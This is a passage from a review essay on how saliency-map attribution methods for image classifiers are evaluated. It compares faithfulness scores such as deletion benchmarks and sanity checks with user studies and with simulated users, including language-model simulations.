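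Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.50 for red fox and 0.40 for kit fox. One map marks the whole animal, and removing the animal lowers the two probabilities to 0.05 and 0.04. Another map marks only the ears, and removing them changes the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.55. The first map gets the better deletion score because the probability of red fox falls further. But the second map shows which part of the animal makes the classifier choose red fox over kit fox, which someone trying to predict the classifier needs to know.

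Elisha and colleagues propose a score for this case. They remove the most important pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the picture, and measure the gap between the two probabilities at each step. If the map explains why the classifier chose $B$ over $A$, the score is

$$\text{CCS} = \operatorname{AUC}_{\alpha}\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the picture without the top share $\alpha$ of pixels, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two probabilities, and AUC is the area under the curve. A high score means that removing the marked pixels turns the decision towards $A$. In the fox example, the gap after removal is −0.01 for the first map and 0.30 for the second.

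The attribution methods that Colin and colleagues tested explain the score of one class at a time, so this mismatch may have contributed to the failure on the foxes. But the new score still comes entirely from the classifier's output, so only an experiment with people could show whether maps that do well on it are more helpful.

### Maps too intricate to read

People may also fail to take in a map that is faithful but complicated. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity from how much a map shrinks under JPEG compression, the standard way to make photo files smaller. A smooth blob shrinks more than scattered specks because its neighbouring pixels are alike. Compressed file size therefore probably matches what a viewer would call complex better than the pixel-by-pixel scores in Klein and colleagues' benchmark do.

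On the huskies and wolves, simpler maps tended to help more, and Grad-CAM's maps, the simplest, helped most. But Grad-CAM also had the least similar patches, and six methods are too few to show whether complexity or similarity mattered. On the leaves, the result for complexity was inconclusive. The maps of foxes were not noticeably more complex than the others, so complexity cannot explain why they failed.

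Simpler maps are not always better. Müller describes a study of bone fractures in which experienced radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones.

### The best map changes with the task

If readability depends on what a map has to show, a method could be best for one classifier and poor for another. The table ranks the six methods by Utility on the two tasks where maps helped. An equals sign marks a tie.

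| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 4= |
| Occlusion | 2 | 4= |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1= |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 3 |
| Plain gradient | 5= | 1= |
| Gradient times Input | 5= | 6 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.13, so a method's rank on one task barely predicts its rank on the other. But this correlation is very uncertain because the top five methods were nearly tied on the leaves. By the third test, people who had studied plain gradient maps and those who had studied Grad-CAM maps were equally accurate, at 82.4%.

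The plain gradient moved from joint last to joint first. Colin and colleagues suggest this may be because its speckled maps suit fine veins better than broad backgrounds. SmoothGrad, which removes much of the speckle, allows a partial test of this explanation. People did better with SmoothGrad than with the plain gradient on the huskies and wolves, and equally well with both on the leaves. Smoothing therefore seems to have helped when the evidence was a large patch, but not when it was a fine line.

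If this account is right, the plain gradient may have marked the right evidence in both cases, but in a form that people could read in only one of them. A faithfulness score would not reflect this difference, because the classifier's output after pixels are removed doesn't depend on whether a person can see a pattern in those pixels.

### When the classifier is right and when it is wrong

Müller's review of 68 studies makes it possible to look for such patterns across many more tasks. Of these studies, 47 compared giving people maps with giving them none. Among those, 26 reported a benefit, 33 reported no effect and 14 reported harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because many studies found different effects under different conditions.

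Maps helped more often in AI-focused tasks, and the evidence was most consistent when people were looking for faults and biases. In these tasks, maps helped mostly when the classifier was wrong, especially when it got a familiar picture wrong. One proposed reason is that people assume a classifier finds the same pictures easy as they do, and a map that marks something odd can correct that assumption.

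In image-focused tasks, by contrast, benefits were rare and occurred mostly when the classifier was right. In a study of doctors by Sayres and colleagues, for example, maps improved diagnosis when the patient had the disease but led doctors to see disease in healthy patients.

A faithful map could do harm when the classifier is wrong, because it marks the evidence behind the wrong answer. An engineer learns something about the classifier from that evidence, but a doctor may spend time on a harmless shadow in the image. A more faithful map would help the engineer locate the fault more precisely, but it would also direct the doctor more precisely to the shadow.

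Müller acknowledges that the line between image-focused and AI-focused tasks is thin. To support the claim about image-focused tasks, Müller cites several studies in which novices learned to tell similar categories apart, including the leaf experiment by Colin and colleagues. But people in that experiment were predicting a classifier's output, and the review elsewhere counts it as AI-focused. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests, and the counts do not measure how large the effects were.

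The choice of method mattered less than Müller expected. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of saliency maps, 18 found differences in performance, nine found none, and the rest did not compare them. Differences were most prominent when people had to name a picture from the fragments a method had selected, because the method then determined everything they could see. Differences were less consistent in other tasks. In one study, people could tell with Grad-CAM that a classifier relied on a flaw in its data, but could only guess with Integrated Gradients. Several other studies found no difference. Müller's explanation is that a map's quality can matter only if the task depends on knowing where something is.

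### Help without faithfulness

If people can do well with an unfaithful map, faithfulness cannot be the only thing that makes maps useful. The obvious candidate for such a map is one made by Guided Backpropagation, the method that helped people most in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment with faces.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether maps depend on the network they are supposed to explain. Everything a network has learned is stored in its parameters, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace those parameters. The researchers randomised several networks one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, even after the network had lost everything it had learned,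 and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training pictures but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation maps changed this time, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations. They conclude that methods that fail these tests cannot help people debug a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats passing these tests as a necessary condition for faithfulness, so a method that passes may still be unfaithful.

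*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the test pictures partly explain why maps for random and trained networks look alike. Many of the pictures contain a single object in the middle. A random network may also respond to that object, so its map can resemble the correct map for the trained network even if the method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for the trained network had to look different from the random network's map. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked both halves of the picture for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

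Guided Backpropagation therefore depends at least partly on the network. But these results are mostly example maps, and they show only that it can highlight the object that matters, not that it can highlight the part of a fox that separates two species. Researchers still use the original check. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, compares its maps with maps from randomised networks and with a map that marks small conspicuous spots without using a classifier.

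The experiment with faces is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that maps can help without being faithful. The salient-object maps in Nguyen and colleagues' study are clearer evidence. They contained no information about the classifier, yet people judged its labels about as well with them as with Grad-CAM. However, that task was image-focused, and similar control maps did not help people in Colin and colleagues' AI-focused task.

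### Should faithfulness predict usefulness?

Defenders of faithfulness can reply that a more faithful map was never supposed to help people perform better. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* says that how well people perform with an explanation is "unrelated to faithfulness", and illustrates this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights. But none of the highlights would show what the system had relied on.

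The same paper describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the system made the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, it may mislead the judge on a point with legal consequences. Even if such explanations made judges more accurate on average, a defendant could not use them to challenge the real grounds for the prediction.

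*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because whoever provides an explanation may want to persuade, while the person receiving it may want something else. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. That is too strong as a general rule, but it fits cases like the classifier that identified nurses by their faces and hairstyles.

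The defenders are right that a weak relation with human performance is no reason to stop caring about faithfulness. But their argument also means that a researcher cannot present a good deletion score as evidence that a map will help its users. Still, it is too strong to call faithfulness and human performance unrelated. The punctuation trick works only while people can see the highlights. Studying them would teach people nothing that helps them predict the system's answers to new texts, which is one reason why Colin and colleagues hid the maps during their tests. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people needed the heatmap to find the feature that decided the answer, and they did much worse when the heatmap was badly wrong.

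A map appears to need some faithfulness, though not perfect faithfulness, to help people predict a classifier or find its faults. Faithfulness isn't enough, because people also have to recognise what the map marks, and the fault has to be one that a location can reveal. Müller describes a study in which people decided whether to recommend a classifier. Maps made their judgements more realistic when the classifier relied on a misleading cue in the pictures, but not when it had learned from wrong labels or when its parameters had been reset. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and rely on the labels.

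Faithfulness seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a map to help people judge whether a label is right, since they can often see the answer in the picture. In a search task, a highlight helps if it falls on the target, whether a classifier or a colleague put it there. A faithful map will highlight the target only if the classifier used the target.

Much the same applies to teaching. Müller found that maps consistently helped as feedback for people learning to distinguish similar categories, such as bird species. Highlights drawn by an ornithologist might work just as well. If a classifier recognised a water bird from the lake behind it, a faithful map would highlight the lake, and learners would learn to look there instead of at the bird.

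## How should attribution methods be compared, if not by benchmark scores alone?

A deletion benchmark measures how a classifier responds when pixels are removed, so it could correctly rank a map that highlights the lake above one that highlights the bird. If Grad-CAM beats Integrated Gradients on deletion, then one classifier, averaged over one set of pictures, loses confidence faster when black pixels cover what Grad-CAM ranks highest than when they cover what Integrated Gradients ranks highest. The result might not hold for another classifier or another way of removing pixels, and it doesn't show that Grad-CAM's maps would help a person more.

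Shanklin and colleagues sort the choices behind that protocol into three kinds: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They use US credit decisions to show how an explanation's use can guide these choices. A lender that turns someone down must state its principal reasons, partly so that the applicant can see where the application fell short. That is a reason to compare the application with one the lender would approve, as a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo does, rather than with a blank form. A general benchmark of saliency maps has no such definite use, so there is no similar basis for choosing between black and blurred pixels as the comparison.

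### Keep the scores, replace them or imitate people

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* would keep tests of faithfulness but separate them strictly from tests of usefulness. Its guidelines rule out assessing faithfulness by eye, against human-drawn labels or through users' performance. It also calls for a graded standard, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for one model, task or kind of input without showing that it is faithful everywhere. Baer and colleagues also value faithfulness scores, but want experiments with people before anyone treats a higher score as a sign of better understanding. Elisha and colleagues consider user studies costly and often specific to one task, and would redesign the scores around the question a user is asking.

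Faithfulness scores are hard to use as a check because nobody knows what counts as a pass. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps seemed to stop helping somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap with the right region, but no formula converts a deletion score of 0.122 into an overlap percentage. Without a pass mark, researchers may go back to preferring whichever method has the lower deletion score.

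Colin and colleagues would make human performance the main measure. Utility scores are low for both wrong and unreadable explanations, because people predict the model's output badly after studying either. Researchers can also use Utility to compare heatmaps with other kinds of explanation, such as concepts.

However, some human measures give high scores to maps that merely persuade people. The table gives an invented example in which people accept or reject a classifier's labels, and a map makes them accept labels more often without helping them tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

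| | No map | Persuasive map |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy if 90% of labels are right | 78% | 90% |
| Accuracy if 50% of labels are right | 70% | 70% |

With a good classifier, the persuasive map raises people's accuracy by 12 points, but they now miss more than half of the classifier's errors. If a study reported only overall accuracy, this map would seem like a good choice for a doctor whose job is to catch those errors. Ratings are even more vulnerable to this problem, because people may rate a convincing map highly whether or not the label is right. Utility avoids much of it, because people have to predict the classifier's answer without seeing a map.

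Other researchers build automatic scores that imitate people. PASTA-score, for example, predicts the ratings annotators would give. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate explanations of predictions from tabular data while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The language model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ones. Faithfulness is one of the eight qualities it rates, but it sees only the explanation and some background, so it can't check what the classifier used any better than a person can. Imitated ratings also have the weaknesses of real ones. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) avoids ratings by training a program to do the user's task.

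### Comparing methods for one user and one task

These positions can be combined by using faithfulness scores to rule out bad methods before people test the rest. For example, a team that runs wildlife cameras could screen methods this way, then test whether the remaining saliency maps help its engineers predict when the classifier will mislabel an animal.

The team should start by naming the user, the task and the outcome. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) lists five purposes for explanations, each with its own measure. For example, an explanation meant to improve a model is measured by how well the model performs after an engineer has changed it, and one meant to teach is measured by how well the learner later does without help. For the camera team, a suitable outcome is how often engineers correctly predict the classifier's answers on new photographs.

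It is also worth checking that the task leaves room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates an upper bound from an ideal user who draws every correct conclusion from the available information. If $R_X$ is that user's expected score with the input, such as a photograph or a scan, and $R_\varnothing$ is the score from background knowledge alone, then the most an explanation could add is

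$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

Suppose guessing whether a scan shows a tumour is right 50% of the time, and an ideal reader of the scan would be right 90% of the time. The bound on improvement over guessing is then 40 points. But if doctors already reach 88% without a map, they can gain at most two points. The bound is the same for every attribution method, so it can rule out a task but can't rank the methods.

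Next, the team should remove methods that fail a faithfulness check on its own classifier. It could compute deletion and insertion scores with several ways of filling in the missing pixels, such as black, blur and the ROAD filling, and include a random map and an edge detector for comparison. Elisha and colleagues found consistent trends when they repeated their tests with blur, noise and other replacements, so the choice of filling need not change the conclusions.

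The team should drop a method only if it fails on both deletion and insertion. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with food photographs, a deletion test alone would have ruled out Grad-CAM, although people recognised the food best with it. The team also should not rank the methods that pass, because even a real difference in faithfulness may not matter to users, as with the two least correct kinds of heatmap in Baer and colleagues' study.

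A user study tests the remaining methods alongside the two control groups that Colin and colleagues used, one with no maps and one with maps unrelated to the classifier. Each group needs different participants. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier study in which participants saw the same pictures first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone could have improved their answers.

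Such a study can be cheap if members of the public can do the task. At Colin and colleagues' rate of $50 for a group of about 30 usable participants, testing four methods and two control groups on one task would cost $300. (If they paid all 1,150 people they recruited, the average was nearer $67 per group.) Baer and colleagues paid about 50 people per group £3 each, or £150 a group. They planned to detect differences of 8.6 percentage points, but people's results varied more than they had assumed, so they could realistically detect a difference of about 10 points between the two most correct kinds of heatmap. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people. Engineers and doctors cost more and are harder to recruit, so a team might test many methods on the public and only the best two or three on professionals.

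The study should include many pictures that the classifier gets wrong, as Colin and colleagues' did, and report results for right and wrong answers separately. This would expose the persuasive map in the table, which raises one figure and lowers the other. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the AI always followed the true rule, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the task. They acknowledge this gap and suggest varying the two separately, which would show whether people notice when a faithful map reveals a mistaken rule. Noticing mistaken rules is the camera team's main reason to have maps.

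Finally, the report should give accuracy, time, confidence and ratings as separate results. Fraud analysts became more confident with explanations without becoming more accurate, and a combined score would have hidden this. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The two groups with the least correct heatmaps predicted the AI's answers little better than by guessing, yet 40% and 37% of them also agreed. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly near zero otherwise. A team could therefore trust ratings only if it already knew that its maps were correct.

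It also helps to ask people what rule they think the classifier follows. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted at least 80% of the classifier's answers, only 12 named the right pattern. Some of the others may have been unable to put what they had learned into words. But an engineer needs to be able to name a fault to fix it, so accurate prediction may not be enough.

If the methods turn out equally helpful, the team can choose the fastest or the easiest to maintain. Such ties may be common, since Müller found that the choice of method mattered less than expected.

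### Simulated users

A team with 20 candidate methods may want to narrow them down before recruiting anyone. Chen and colleagues' procedure, SimEvals, does this with a separate machine-learning model, called an agent, that takes the place of the participant:

1. Choose a question that users would have to answer, such as what the classifier will predict for a given case.
2. Collect many cases, and give each the information a participant would see, including the explanation.
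3. Train the agent to answer the question from that information.
4. Test it on new cases, and repeat everything for each kind of explanation.

If the agent does much better with one explanation than with another, the first contains more information that is useful for the task.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks that used tables of data. The first was to predict a classifier's answer, the second was to say whether raising one feature would raise the classifier's output, and the third was to detect whether the training data had a fault, with missing values replaced by an average. The human results for the first task come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people per group, who practised on 15 examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Besides LIME and SHAP, it includes Anchors, which gives a simple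 rule for each prediction, and GAM, a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer | LIME | 94.2 | 81.9 |
| | Anchors | 89.2 | 75.8 |
| | None | 82.3 | 70.7 |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 94.5 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| | None | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Detect the data fault | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
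| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | None | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The agents' figures for the first two tasks come from training on 16 examples, about as many as the participants practised on. The agents' results match people's well where the gaps between explanations are large. LIME was clearly best for both agents and people on the second task, and clearly worse than SHAP and GAM on the third, so no single ranking of the three explanations could have predicted both results. However, the agents were far more accurate than people, and Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. They intend SimEvals to select candidates for a user study, not to replace it.

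*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals with an existing user study of fraud detection. Neither found a significant difference among three explanation methods. This agreement is weak evidence that SimEvals can predict the results of user studies, because the two would also agree if neither could detect a real difference.

Saliency maps would be a harder test. An agent can learn to read a pattern of scattered specks that looks like noise to a person, so maps that nobody can use might score well. It can also learn to ignore an explanation that could mislead a person. On the second task, people did somewhat worse with SHAP than with no explanation, although the difference was not significant. And if the map gives away the classifier's answer, the agent may learn to read that answer from the map.

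More recent work uses language models that need no training for the task. *ConSim* (2025) has them predict a classifier's answers from explanations that list concepts, as an approximation that could justify a later study with people. Kenny and colleagues ran the broadest test, giving adapted versions of five published user studies to 14 models that accept text and images. For each study, they ranked the explanations by the models' results and compared this ranking with the human one. The average rank correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.51 for whether people would follow advice after a loan rejection to 0.76 for how much an explanation made people want to see a recommended film.

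This is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because three of the five studies compared only three kinds of explanation. A random order of three matches the human order one time in six and has a correlation of at least 0.5 with it half the time. In those studies, the models matched the human order exactly in 18 of 42 cases, compared with 7 expected by chance. However, the models probably make similar mistakes, so these are not 42 independent tests. Performance also varied between tasks. Two Claude models matched the human order exactly on teaching and on deciding when to rely on an AI, but had a correlation of −0.50 with it on improving a model.

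Kenny and colleagues also explain when a simulated ranking should be right. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average result with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The model is sure to put two explanations in the right order if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose people score 80% with a map and 62% without one, while the language model scores 95% and 85%. The model overestimates people's scores by 15 and 23 points. These errors differ by 8 points, less than the 18-point gap between the human scores, so the model still ranks the two conditions correctly. But if people score 80% with one attribution method and 78% with another, errors that differ by three points could reverse the ranking. Kenny and colleagues expect the most reliable rankings for explanations of clearly different kinds. Two attribution methods are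 difficult to rank because both produce heatmaps. None of the five studies used heatmaps over photographs.

They suggest starting with about 100 simulated trials, which preserved 93% of the pairwise orders in each model's full results. The 93% figure measures how stable the model's own ranking is, not whether people would agree with it, and more trials can make a ranking very stable even if it is wrong.

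Persuasive explanations can also mislead language models. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models judged answers about objects in photographs. They rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given, but only 57.5% when one was. Comparing saliency maps with such judges could favor the same persuasive maps that human ratings favor. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), which studies charts, recommends using simulated viewers to explore early designs and compare candidates, but not for a final evaluation. This advice seems right for saliency maps too.

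### What it would take to validate a score

A score that reliably predicted which maps help people would make many user studies unnecessary. An easy first test is to check whether the score ranks methods consistently across images, as Fresz and colleagues did for their own scores.

The score then has to predict human performance across about 30 methods. At Colin and colleagues' rate, testing these methods and two control groups on three tasks would cost $4,800. If there are too few suitable methods, researchers could add versions of the same method with different settings, or maps they have deliberately shifted or blurred. However, ten versions of SmoothGrad provide much less evidence than ten unrelated methods.

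The tasks should be ones where the choice of map matters, and they should differ in what people need from a map. One could involve a broad background cue, another a fine detail and a third a search for something small. If the score is meant to pick the better of two maps for a single picture, each picture needs many judgments. A study would need 960 people for one method if each of 150 pictures were judged by 96 people with a map and 96 without, and each person judged 30 pictures.

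Most importantly, a score should predict results that weren't used to design it. Researchers who try enough formulas on six methods will find one that fits. The visual similarity of highlighted patches, for instance, tracked Utility closely on the huskies and wolves but not reliably on the leaves. A fair test would fix the formula using one group of methods and then predict how much the others help people. Related methods should stay in the same group, so that the score doesn't get credit for predicting SmoothGrad after its designers have seen the results for the plain gradient. The score should also predict results on at least one new task.

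A correlation alone doesn't show how much accuracy people lose when they choose a method by its score. On the huskies and wolves, choosing the plain gradient over Grad-CAM because it scored higher would lower people's accuracy by about 17 percentage points. On the leaves, always using Grad-CAM would lower it by only about two points compared with the best method. A new score is therefore worth computing only if it does better than a simple rule such as "use Grad-CAM".

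Even a score that passes could stop working once researchers optimise for it. The version of RISE guided by PASTA-score suggests this, since it produced misleading maps. The held-out methods should therefore include some that researchers designed to do well on the new score.
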